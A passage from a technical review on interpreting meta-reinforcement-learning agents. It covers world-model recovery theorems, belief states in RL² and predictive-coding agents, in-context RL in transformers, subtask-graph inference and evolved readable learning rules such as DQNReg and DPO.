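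Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random play, with ten agents for each amount. A simplified version of the procedure gave these average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Goal depth | After 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
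| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

For scale, each action led to at most five states, so the possible outcomes had an average probability of at least 0.2. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked when an agent did well on average, which makes the result more useful than its strict conditions suggest.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that they learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to exist, but not that agents trained without one develop it. This fits the left-hand column, where deeper goals hardly reduced the error of agents with little experience, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering their inaccurate models.

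### From a recoverable model to an explanation

Richens and Everitt conclude that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. That model describes the system being controlled. If an agent pushes a door, for example, a person could learn from the model how often the door opens, but not how the agent came to push it.

The extraction procedure would work perfectly on an enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and situation. Yet the number 0.3 appears nowhere in the table, and looking up an action does not involve estimating how often the door opens. The observer calculates the 0.3. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The agent in the proof also has no way to report the model, since it outputs only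 actions.

A recovered model can still support a post-hoc explanation. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure also works on an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. An agent whose model has the door opening half the time would switch at 5 instead of 3. The explanation "it acts as if the door opens half the time" would predict its choices in many other situations. But this version assumes that the agent has a model. The explanation is faithful only if some such estimate helps to produce the action, and we can't determine that from the agent's choices alone.

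### Where meta-RL agents fall outside the theorems

An RL² agent trained on the slot machines does not meet several of the conditions. It has no input for goals, because it has only ever collected coins, so an observer cannot offer it the two bets. Its task is also partly hidden. Treating the agent's belief state as the state of the environment might get around this, but the proof needs the agent to return to the same state again and again, and some belief states cannot be reached from others. After five pulls, for example, the agent cannot go back to having no evidence.

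Richens and colleagues left open the case where some information is hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their result to partly observed environments and to agents that randomize. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines the agent's memory instead of its policy, and uses RL²-style recurrent agents as a baseline.

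The theorem about shifts fits the slot machines better in one respect, because pulling a lever does not change its payout rate. It does not cover Alchemy, where a potion changes the stone, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, while a meta-RL agent has to find out from its rewards and loses some reward in the process. If a meta-RL agent adapts well, part of the causal information may have come from its experience in the new task rather than from training.

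The hardest condition to meet is good performance across the whole set of shifts or goals. An agent trained on machines whose rates always add up to one can play them well by tracking a single number, so its success there does not require a model of two independent rates. Outside the task distribution, where people are most likely to need an explanation, low regret is not guaranteed, so an accurate model is not guaranteed either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly argues that it is unrealistic to expect general agents to model their world accurately everywhere, and proposes certifying them for specific tasks instead.

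### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict sequences. These networks are not agents, since they don't act or collect rewards. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

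The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, which had generated the data. Their method retrains the network on a small amount of new data and examines how it extrapolates. A network that had learned the mechanics should treat two situations alike when the masses, relative positions and velocities are alike, but this one often did not. The researchers also retrained it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

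Networks trained on the board game Othello predicted a legal move as their top choice about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real boards. This suggests that the networks had kept enough information to predict legal moves but lost some other information about the board.

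These findings do not contradict the theorems. The orbit network can predict the next state, which is close to what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model, but it lacks a general law that would help with new questions. So even a fully recovered and accurate set of transition probabilities might not contain the rule a person would want as an explanation.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. That setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of them the network received.

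With only the last two positions, the network's internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the figure for force fell to about 0.9, but the network encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. A short calculation suggests why. If $r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $a_t$ the acceleration, then

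$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t.$$

A network given two positions has everything it needs to predict the next one except the acceleration, which comes from the force, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The network that saw more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing on accuracy alone would therefore have picked the network that had learned less about forces. The two-position network did not output Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found the force in its activity because they already knew to look for it.

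## What does the agent's memory record as it learns a new task?

In simple tasks, the memory of a trained RL² agent holds enough information to work out the optimal belief state, along with details irrelevant to the best choice. Training the agent to also predict its next observation reduces this irrelevant detail, but researchers have shown this only in tasks small enough that they could calculate the correct beliefs.

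### Why training favors Bayes-optimal behavior

The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the average score across tasks, without explicitly using probabilities. Many different tasks can produce the same history, and an agent that has seen only that history must act the same way in all of them. It scores best by picking the action with the highest average score over those tasks, with each task counted as often as it occurs.

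Suppose the two slot machines have win rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent starts each of 60,000 training trials by pulling the left machine four times. About 3,000 of these trials will begin with three wins followed by a loss, and in about 2,000 of those, a fifth pull of the left machine would win. Nobody tells the agent that the chance is 2/3, but it earns the most reward in training by acting on that figure.

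In symbols, let $h$ be the history up to some step, $M$ the task and $G$ the reward still to come. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_h p(h) \sum_M p(M \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid M, h].$$

The term $p(M \mid h)$ is the belief state, the probability of each task given the history. The outer loop never computes it, but it enters the average because tasks that fit a history well produce that history more often. An agent that maximizes total reward is therefore Bayes-optimal, however it works internally. For training to produce such an agent, the network must be able to represent the best policy and the outer loop must find it.

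### The belief after four pulls

Before the first pull, every win rate $p$ for the left machine is equally likely. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1,1), where Beta($\alpha,\beta$) has a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each win adds one to $\alpha$ and each loss adds one to $\beta$, so three wins and a loss turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,2), with a mean of 2/3. The untried right machine stays at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 1/2. Its win rate is more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.18 for the left machine.

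The order of the wins makes no difference. If the left machine's rate is $p$, three wins and then a loss have probability $p \cdot p \cdot p \cdot (1-p)$, and any other order of those results has the same probability. An optimal agent therefore needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine. After 20 pulls there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. A summary that keeps everything relevant to the choice is a sufficient statistic, and it is minimal if it keeps nothing else.

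The optimal agent in the experiments below gives each machine a number, the Gittins index, which combines the machine's expected payoff with the value of learning about it. The agent then pulls the machine with the higher index.

### Evidence from behavior

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared RL² with an agent called RL¹. They erased RL¹'s memory after every episode, but from the second episode on they told it which task it was in. In one test, the agents chose between two machines, one that always paid a coin and one that never did, and each pull was an episode. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then stayed with the paying machine, averaging 9.5 coins in ten pulls. The two agents also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal hidden at one end.

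Alver and Precup conclude that RL² carries a belief about the current task from one episode to the next. This would explain some known failures. When rewards are rare, the agent has little evidence for updating its belief. An RL² agent trained only to make a simulated robot walk forward has never had to consider that the task might be to walk backward. The Alchemy result also fits, because that agent played well once researchers gave it the ideal observer's belief state.

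However, the comparison shows only that RL²'s memory is as useful as being told the task. An agent that recorded every pull and payout could also have collected 9.5 coins.

### Comparing the network with the optimal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined the agent's memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used four bandit tasks, in which networks learned from reward, and ten prediction tasks, in which networks learned from the observations they had to predict, all with known optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, even in 30-step trials after training on 20-step trials. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behavior.

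The researchers then treated each agent as a state machine, which has an internal state, a rule for updating that state after each input, and a rule for turning it into an output. For the optimal bandit player, the state is the four counts, the update adds one to a count, and the output is the slot machine with the higher Gittins index. For the network, the state is 512 numbers, and the trained weights supply both rules. One state machine simulates another if the other's states can be consistently translated into its own, so that both go through matching states and give the same outputs.

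For the two-armed bandit, the test works like this:

1. Let the trained network play, and feed the same pulls and payouts to the optimal agent.
2. Reduce the network's 512 numbers to the four combinations that vary most. These keep 96% of the variation.
3. Using 500 trials, train a small translator network to turn the reduced state into the optimal agent's state.
4. On 500 new trials, measure the mean squared difference between the translated state and the optimal agent's actual state. This is the state dissimilarity.
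5. Let the optimal agent choose from the translated state, and compare the expected reward with what the network's own choices would earn. The gap is the output dissimilarity.
6. Train another translator to turn the optimal agent's state into the network's, and repeat both measurements in that direction.

If all four figures are low, the two agents compute in essentially the same way. Mikulik and colleagues found low figures when they translated the network's state into the optimal agent's, but the output dissimilarity was often substantial in the other direction.

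They suspect that the network remembers the order of events. The optimal agent ends in the same state whether the left machine gives win-win-win-loss or loss-win-win-win, but the network may end in two different states. A translator can turn both network states into the same set of counts, but it cannot tell from those counts which state the network was in. Training does not penalize the extra detail, so there is no reason for the network to lose it.

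Translating counts into a network state often failed, but this direction matters more for explaining an agent than translating the state into counts, which only reads the memory. It lets researchers overwrite the memory and check what the network does next, which is an intervention on the agent's own causal graph. Success would have been good evidence that the belief produces the choice. The failure is harder to interpret because the researchers set everything outside the main combinations to its average value, which may have put the network in states it never reaches in play.

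### Why decoding alone is weak evidence

A simpler test would stop at step 4, but being able to read the counts from the memory with a probe is not enough to show that the network keeps count. Mikulik and colleagues ran the same test on untrained networks with random weights, and in the bandits the state dissimilarity was often about as low as after training.

A large random recurrent network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for each history. A flexible enough probe can then recover the number of wins from the pattern even if the network has not counted them, just as a viewer could count the wins in a video of the game. The output dissimilarity distinguishes such a network from one that counts, because an untrained network's choices do not match those that an optimal agent would make from the translated counts. The same caution applies to probes in chess networks.

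### Training the memory to predict

Reward does not push a network to discard useless detail. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tried prediction instead. Their agent resembles VariBAD but allows the hidden facts to change during a trial. Its recurrent network, with 256 units, passes on only a few numbers, called the bottleneck, which give the mean and spread of some hidden variables. From these and the agent's next action, two decoder networks predict the next observation and reward. The policy network sees only the bottleneck, and its training on reward does not change the recurrent network. At each step, the predictive part is trained to raise

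$$\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big].$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $r$ a reward, $a$ an action and $m$ the hidden variables, and $q_t$ is the bottleneck's distribution over those variables at step $t$. The first two terms rise as predictions improve. The KL term penalizes changes in the belief by measuring how far the distribution has moved since the previous step. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, which keeps the penalty small.

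For comparison, the researchers trained an RL² agent with the same layers, including a bottleneck, but no decoders. It learned everything from reward. They tested both agents on six classes of task:

| Task | What is hidden | Optimal belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Each machine's win rate | Pulls and wins on each machine |
| Dynamic bandit | Which of two payout rates each machine has now | A probability for each machine |
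| Tiger | Which of two doors hides a tiger | Probability that it is on the left |
| Dynamic Tiger | The same, but the tiger may move | Probability that it is on the left |
| Oracle bandit | Which of ten machines pays 5 | A probability for each of the ten |
| Latent goal cart | Which end of a track is the goal | Probability of one end |

In the Tiger tasks, the agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses one point and gives a hint that is correct either 70% or 80% of the time. With 80% hints, after two in a row for "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. Opening the right-hand door then earns about 3.5 points on average. In the dynamic version, the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step. After one more step without a hint, the probability falls to 85%,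 and opening the right-hand door would lose about 6 points on average.

Both agents earned close to the optimal return on most tasks, but their bottlenecks showed a difference in what they had learned. In the two-armed bandit, the predictive agent's state dissimilarity was 0.018 when the researchers translated its bottleneck into the optimal belief and 0.008 in the other direction. For RL² it was 0.054 in both directions. RL² also had a bottleneck, so a bottleneck alone is not enough to produce a state that closely matches the optimal belief. Across the tasks, the predictive agent did consistently better than RL² at the translation from optimal belief to network, where Mikulik and colleagues had found the mismatch.

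The recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, did not become compact in either agent. In the two-armed bandit, its state dissimilarity for this translation was 0.21 in the predictive agent and 0.11 in RL². The recurrent network therefore passes the compact belief to the policy but stores the past in a different form.

### The oracle bandit

The scores did differ on two tasks. One was the dynamic Tiger task with 70% hints, where only the predictive agent came close to the optimal return. The other was the oracle bandit, which gives an agent six pulls in a game much like the eleven-machine one that Wang and colleagues' RL² agent had solved. The oracle machine's payment shows which of the other ten pays 5 instead of 1. For example, a payment of 0.3 means machine 3. An agent that pulls the oracle first and follows the hint collects 25.55 on average, before discounting,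 compared with 14.4 for one that ignores the oracle and tries new machines until it finds the right one.

The predictive agent learned to play optimally. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the hint consistently. Someone who saw only that first pull would probably say the agent wanted to find out which machine paid 5, which is plausible, but RL²'s later pulls only partly support this explanation.

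Kuo and colleagues say their RL² agent had to work out the hint from the size of the reward, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent received it in a more structured code.

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether better beliefs help when the task changes. They took agents trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% hints and tested them with 80% hints, without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, near the optimum, while RL²'s was −25.56. But RL² had already performed worse on the training task, so some of the gap may not come from the change in hints. In a separate test, agents trained on oracle bandits in which the winning machine was always one of numbers 1 to 5, and then on bandits in which it was one of numbers 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new set faster.

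The researchers changed one part of the design at a time to see which parts mattered. Without the KL term, the bottleneck became less like the optimal belief on most tasks. The effect was largest in the oracle bandit, where the output dissimilarity rose by 0.56 in the direction that overwrites the network's state. Training the recurrent network on reward as well as prediction made the match to the optimal belief slightly better in the two-armed bandit and worse in the oracle bandit, so prediction alone seems to be enough. The predictive agent took 30 to 40% longer to train than RL².

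### What "interpretable" means here

Kuo and colleagues call the bottleneck interpretable because its states correspond closely to Bayes-optimal belief states. But the numbers in it have no labels, so to read a state as "the tiger is 94% likely to be on the left", a researcher first has to calculate the optimal belief at every step of several hundred trials and train a translator on the results.

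The test therefore works only on tasks whose optimal beliefs researchers can compute, as Kuo and colleagues acknowledge. In such a task, a person could also work out the correct belief from the history alone. Examining the agent's internal state is still useful for finding out whether its belief differs from the correct one, as it seems to for RL² on the oracle bandit. If nobody can solve the task exactly, researchers have nothing to train the translator on. Mikulik and colleagues note that their method can compare any two agents, but a match between two opaque agents would not reveal what either one believes. An agent whose task model is symbolic by design would not need a translator.

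### Transformers that learn from a record

A recurrent network must compress its past into a fixed set of numbers. A transformer instead takes in a record of its past observations, actions and rewards, called the context, each time it acts. The question for a transformer is what it computes from this record. When a transformer learns a new task from the context alone, with its weights frozen, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

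Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that one layer of simplified ("linear") attention can carry out two textbook learning rules, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA estimates the value of an action in a given state as $\mathbf{w}^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of features describing the state and action and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of adjustable numbers. After $n$ steps it updates them to

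$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[\,r_{i+1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top\phi_{i+1} - \mathbf{w}^\top\phi_i\,\big]\,\phi_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is the prediction error: the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action, minus the estimate for the current one.

An attention layer multiplies the contribution of each entry in its context by a score and adds up the results. In Liang and Lai's construction, each entry holds the features of one step, the features of the next step and the reward, and one extra entry holds $\mathbf{w}$. One weight matrix makes each step's score equal to the bracketed term, and another makes its contribution equal to $\alpha\phi_i$. The sum divided by $n$ is the SARSA update.

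Liang and Lai also proved that training reaches such weights if it starts close enough to them and the training worlds are varied enough. In their experiments, layers trained on 5,000 random worlds with nine states and four actions learned the predicted weights, apart from a scale factor. In 100 new worlds, these layers improved their policies almost exactly as the textbook rules did.

A researcher can write such a layer's learning rule as a formula. But Liang and Lai chose the rule in advance and trained the layer to copy its updates, so the result shows what attention can do but not which rule a transformer would develop if it learned from reward. A single-head layer with softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, did not fully match the textbook rules.

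A learning rule of this kind does not have to produce a Bayesian belief. Suppose a simple version of SARSA estimates the left machine's payout, starting at 0.5 and moving a fifth of the way toward each result. Three wins and then a loss bring the estimate to 0.60, while a loss followed by three wins brings it to 0.69. The Bayesian answer is 2/3 in both cases.

### A test of posterior sampling

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used the effect of order to test the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* DPT learns from records labeled with the best action, not from reward. In theory, with a powerful enough network and unlimited data, it performs posterior sampling, acting as if one task drawn at random from its belief state were the true one. After three wins and a loss on the left machine, a posterior sampler would pull the untried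 right machine a third of the time, because that machine has a one-in-three chance of being better.

The action probabilities of any posterior sampler in these bandits must depend only on the sufficient statistic, so rearranging the record must leave them unchanged. They must also equal the average of the probabilities it would have after further pulls, weighted by how likely it predicts each outcome to be (the martingale property). In the example, another pull of the left machine wins with probability 2/3, which would lower the chance of choosing the right machine to 2/7. A loss would raise it to 3/7. The average is $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac27 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac37 = \tfrac13$, the same as before the pull.

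Chen and colleagues rearranged records so that the lowest rewards came first. Where rewards were not just wins and losses, they also replaced each machine's rewards with different ones that had the same average. They used 5,000 records for each test and varied the records' length. DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test, on all three kinds of bandit.

DPT does not predict rewards, so it cannot continue a record by itself. To test the martingale property, the researchers built two variants that can. One failed every test, and the other, GDPT, passed only two. GDPT still scored about as well as Thompson sampling, the standard form of posterior sampling, in bandits with normally distributed rewards. The researchers also tried an architecture that ignores order. It passed the sorting test automatically but failed the tests with replaced rewards and the martingale tests,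 so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

These tests show that the differences are real, but with 5,000 records they would detect even a small difference. The replacement rewards were also nearly twice as spread out as real ones, so the networks received records unlike any in their training. This might affect a network that samples well on ordinary records, though it would not affect an exact posterior sampler.

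A Bayes-optimal agent needs only its belief state and the time left to make its choices, so it has no reason to choose differently if its record is reordered. It can still violate the martingale property, because it may pull a machine now to learn about it while expecting to abandon it later. Chen and colleagues' results do not directly apply to RL² agents, because these learn from reward and have a different kind of memory, but Mikulik and colleagues suspected that RL² agents' memory also retains some information about order.

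## Can an agent be built so that its task model or learning rule is readable?

Both can be made readable on a small scale. Researchers have built an agent that infers a diagram of a new task, with named parts, and found learning rules that fit on one or two lines. But people had to name the diagram's parts beforehand, and the short rules use only a few inputs. DiscoRL, a learned rule that beats hand-designed ones on Atari games, is a neural network rather than a short formula.

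### A task model with named parts

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn et al., 2020) introduces MSGI, a meta-RL agent for tasks in which some subtasks make others possible. MSGI represents each task as a subtask graph, which records what must be done before each subtask becomes possible and how much reward the subtask gives. The graph changes from task to task, so the agent explores for a few episodes and infers the graph from its records. A second policy then uses the inferred graph to try to maximize reward.

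At every step, the agent observes which subtasks it has completed and which are possible now. To find the precondition of a subtask, it needs a logical rule that predicts from the completed subtasks whether that subtask is possible. Learning logical rules from examples is called inductive logic programming, and MSGI does it with decision trees.

One of the test domains is a crafting game modeled on Minecraft. Suppose that making a pickaxe requires stone and a stick, and that the agent can also collect string, which is irrelevant. The agent has seen six combinations:

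| Record | Stone | Stick | String | Pickaxe possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no |

The tree starts with the question that best separates the "yes" records from the "no" records. The measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" records in a group. It is zero when all the records in a group have the same label. For the six records together, $p$ is 1/3 and the impurity is 0.44.

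1. Asking about string gives two groups of three, each with one "yes". The average impurity is still 0.44, so the question is useless.
2. Asking about the stick gives a group of four with two "yes" records and a group of two with none. The average falls to 0.33.
3. Asking about stone gives a group of three with two "yes" records and a group of three with none. The average is 0.22, so the tree asks about stone first.
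4. Among the three records with stone, asking about the stick separates "yes" from "no" perfectly, and the tree is finished.

The tree translates into the rule "stone AND stick". If there were several ways to make a pickaxe, the rule would join them with OR. The agent estimates the reward for each subtask by averaging the rewards it has received for that subtask.

The result depends on what the agent has tried. Record 3 is the only one with stone but no stick. Without it, the question about stone would have separated the other five records perfectly, and the agent would have concluded that stone was enough. Sohn and colleagues therefore give the exploring policy a bonus during training for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks. The bonus is larger when subtasks that have rarely been possible are possible, or when subtasks that are usually possible are not.

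The second policy uses the graph to calculate how much each subtask would add to the attainable reward. If mining iron earns a high reward and requires a pickaxe, collecting stone gets credit for leading to the pickaxe and the iron, while collecting string gets none. An explanation such as "it is fetching stone because it needs a pickaxe to mine iron" is faithful because the policy acts on the graph. One can test this by deleting the link between stone and the pickaxe and checking that the credit disappears.

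The graph explains only the moves made after exploration. While MSGI explores, a recurrent network chooses the subtasks, and its choices are as hard to interpret as those of an RL² agent. The graph would not explain why the agent tries a new subtask, the equivalent of pulling an untried slot machine. It also doesn't explain how the agent walks to the stone and picks it up, which a separately trained policy controls.

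### How well it worked, and what people supplied

Sohn and colleagues trained on 200 graphs in the crafting game and tested on 440 others, with 10 to 26 subtasks each. MSGI outscored RL² there and in a second grid world with randomly generated preconditions. With more episodes to explore than in training, MSGI kept improving, while RL² stopped improving or got worse on most of the test sets.

Readability did not reduce measured performance here, but the setup gave MSGI an advantage over RL². Both agents could see which subtasks were complete and which were possible. MSGI also had a built-in assumption that logical preconditions link the two, and a ready-made way to act on those preconditions. RL² had to learn both the link and how to use it from reward.

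The trained exploration helped too. In the second grid world's deepest graphs, it completed or made possible 75% of subtasks at least once, compared with 58% for random exploration. The gap was smaller in the crafting game, 90% against 85%. In one crafting task, though, the random explorer never reached a state where it could smelt gold or craft a necklace, so it could not infer what those subtasks required.

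Sohn and colleagues also tried the method on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players must construct some buildings before they can construct others. After 20 episodes, the agent had inferred 163 preconditions. Its rules were right more than 94% of the time when they marked something as possible, and they identified more than 96% of the cases in which it was possible. The game's preconditions never change, however, so the researchers did no training across tasks, and the experiment tests the inference method but provides little evidence about meta-RL.

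People had to supply a good deal beforehand:

- the list of subtasks, with their names
- a signal for whether each subtask is complete and whether it is possible
- a trained policy for carrying out each subtask
- the formula that turns a graph into choices.

The subtask names make the graph readable. If the subtasks were numbered 1 to 26 instead, the agent would play just as well, but a person would learn much less from a condition like "4 AND 7".

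VariBAD infers its task as a few learned variables and doesn't need such a list. But unlike the entries in MSGI, whose meanings are fixed by the environment, these variables have no guaranteed meaning. Suppose one of them is high when the hidden goal is probably on the left. Reversing its sign, with a matching change in the networks that use it, would leave every prediction and action the same, so training doesn't favor either version. Two training runs may also divide the same information among their variables differently. Kuo and colleagues therefore needed a translator to compare their agent's bottleneck with the correct beliefs.

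### Evolving a learning rule

A subtask graph describes one task. Other researchers have looked for readable learning rules. In RL², the learning rule is hidden in the weights of the recurrent network. In the work below, the outer loop searches for a rule that updates a new agent's weights to train it from scratch, often over millions of steps. These rules are meant for a wide range of environments, and they don't adapt an agent as quickly as RL² does.

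In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. They started from DQN, a standard method in which a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. DQN compares this estimate with a target $Y$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. DQN's loss is $\delta^2$, where $\delta = Q(s,a) - Y$.

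The search kept a population of 300 candidate formulas. In each round, it drew 25 at random, changed one part of the best one, and replaced the oldest formula in the population with the result. To score a formula, the program trained agents with it on a few simple games. The program stopped testing a formula if agents trained with it could not balance a pole on a cart. The search ran on 300 processors for about three days and covered some 20,000 formulas.

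Starting from random formulas and training on two games, the search rediscovered DQN's loss. With only the pole-balancing game, it found a version without the discount, so the training tasks had left their mark on the rule. Starting from DQN, with three small grid worlds as training tasks, it found a new loss, DQNReg:

$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = 0.1\,Q(s,a) + \delta^2.$$

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version of it on almost all the simple games. It also did well on Atari games, which look nothing like the grid worlds. On Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN and 44,127 for the improved version. The paper reports results for only four Atari games and takes the other algorithms' scores from earlier publications.

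Because the rule is a formula, a reader can work out its effect by hand. For a given target $Y$, the loss is lowest at $Q = Y - 0.05$, so each estimate settles slightly below its target. The target includes the next estimate, which is also too low, so the shortfalls add up. With a discount of 0.99, they can reach $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$ points in a long episode. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates did stay below the true values to the end of training, while DQN often overestimated them.

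Co-Reyes and colleagues think DQNReg works because it counteracts overestimation in DQN, which takes the highest of several noisy estimates and so tends to get a value that is too high. But the algebra also shows that a network that fitted its targets perfectly would simply act as if it lost 0.05 points at every step. Although the rule is readable, it isn't obvious why that should help so much, and Co-Reyes and colleagues say the loss needs further analysis.

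Their second discovery, DQNClipped, is harder to read because it is the sum of two terms, each of which is the larger of two quantities. The researchers had to track which quantity was larger in each term during training to find out what the rule does. About 95% of the time it behaved like DQN, and the rest of the time, mostly early on, it pushed the value estimates down.

### Turning a learned network into a formula

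Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, trained a network and then wrote a formula to replace it. They worked on PPO, a popular method that improves a policy in small steps. For each action, PPO uses the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and the ratio $r$, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO raises $r$ for good actions and lowers it for bad ones, but stops once $r$ has changed by a set amount, typically 20%.

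PPO belongs to a family of methods that maximize the expected advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy. In theory, each method is guaranteed to improve the policy if its penalty meets a few conditions. Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's penalty with a small network whose structure ensures that it meets those conditions. An evolutionary outer loop adjusted this network for two days so that a simulated four-legged robot trained with it would walk well. They call the resulting method LPO.

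The penalty depends only on $r$ and $A$, so a single color map shows everything the network does. The researchers saw two consistent features in it and wrote a formula with both:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A-2\tanh\tfrac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge 0\\[2pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\log r-0.6\tanh\tfrac{A\log r}{0.6}\big) & A<0\end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The method with this penalty is called DPO.

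The first feature concerns good actions. If an action has an advantage of 1 and has already become 50% more likely, DPO still pushes its probability up at 94% of the original strength, whereas PPO would have stopped at 20% more likely. With an advantage of 4, DPO's push would fall to 42%. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism, since a very large advantage may be an estimation error.

The second feature is how DPO treats bad actions. PPO lowers the probability of an action with an advantage of −1 until it reaches 80% of its old value, then stops changing it. DPO lowers it to about 56% and raises it again if it falls further. The DPO agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look poor. Its policy stayed more random than PPO's throughout training, although the score did not directly reward randomness.

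DPO performed as well as LPO on the simulated robots, so making the rule readable caused no measurable loss in performance. Both beat PPO on most of the robots, including robots that the outer loop had never used. DPO's formula approximates the network's map but omits its sharp spikes near $r = 1$, because adding them did not improve performance.

The method was readable partly by design. Lu and colleagues decided against giving the network more information, such as how far training had progressed, in part because extra inputs would have made it harder to analyze. They did not measure how much this restriction reduced performance. They also started the network close to PPO. A version that started from scratch learned a few PPO-like features but performed much worse than LPO.

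### How far formulas scale

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens with more inputs in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They started with learned networks that replace different parts of reinforcement learning, including LPO and several optimizers, which turn gradients into weight changes. For each network, they tried up to two ways of getting a readable rule. The first, symbolic distillation, searches automatically for a formula that gives the same outputs as the network. In the second, a language model, o3-mini, starts from a standard method and proposes new ones as code, guided by the scores of its earlier attempts.

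| Learned network | Inputs | Distilled formula | Language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, all computed from $r$ and $A$ | About as good as the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Poor | Best on both |
| OPEN, an optimizer with many inputs | About 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 per step | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
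| LPG, a full update rule with memory | 19 per step | Not tried | Not tried |

The distilled formulas did no better on new tasks than the networks, although earlier work had suggested that formulas would generalize better. With OPEN's inputs, the search converged on nearly constant formulas, and the language model could not use the extra inputs well.

Rules with memory are even harder to distill. A formula that covered 20 past steps with 19 inputs each would need 380 variables, which Goldie and colleagues considered computationally infeasible. This is a problem for distilling an RL² agent, whose learning rule is a recurrent network. The language model needs an existing method to start from, and LPG had no suitable standard one. For OPEN with memory, the language model's best code was nearly identical to Adam, the standard optimizer it had started from, so the good result is little evidence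 that it can discover new rules.

Goldie and colleagues rated the networks "bad" for interpretability, the distilled formulas "medium" and the language model's code "good". The formulas were rated below the code because they contain many constants that obscure what they do, while the code is generated with plain-language explanations. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not test whether people understood the rules. They also trained each rule only once, so some differences may be due to luck.

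### DiscoRL: a strong rule that is a network

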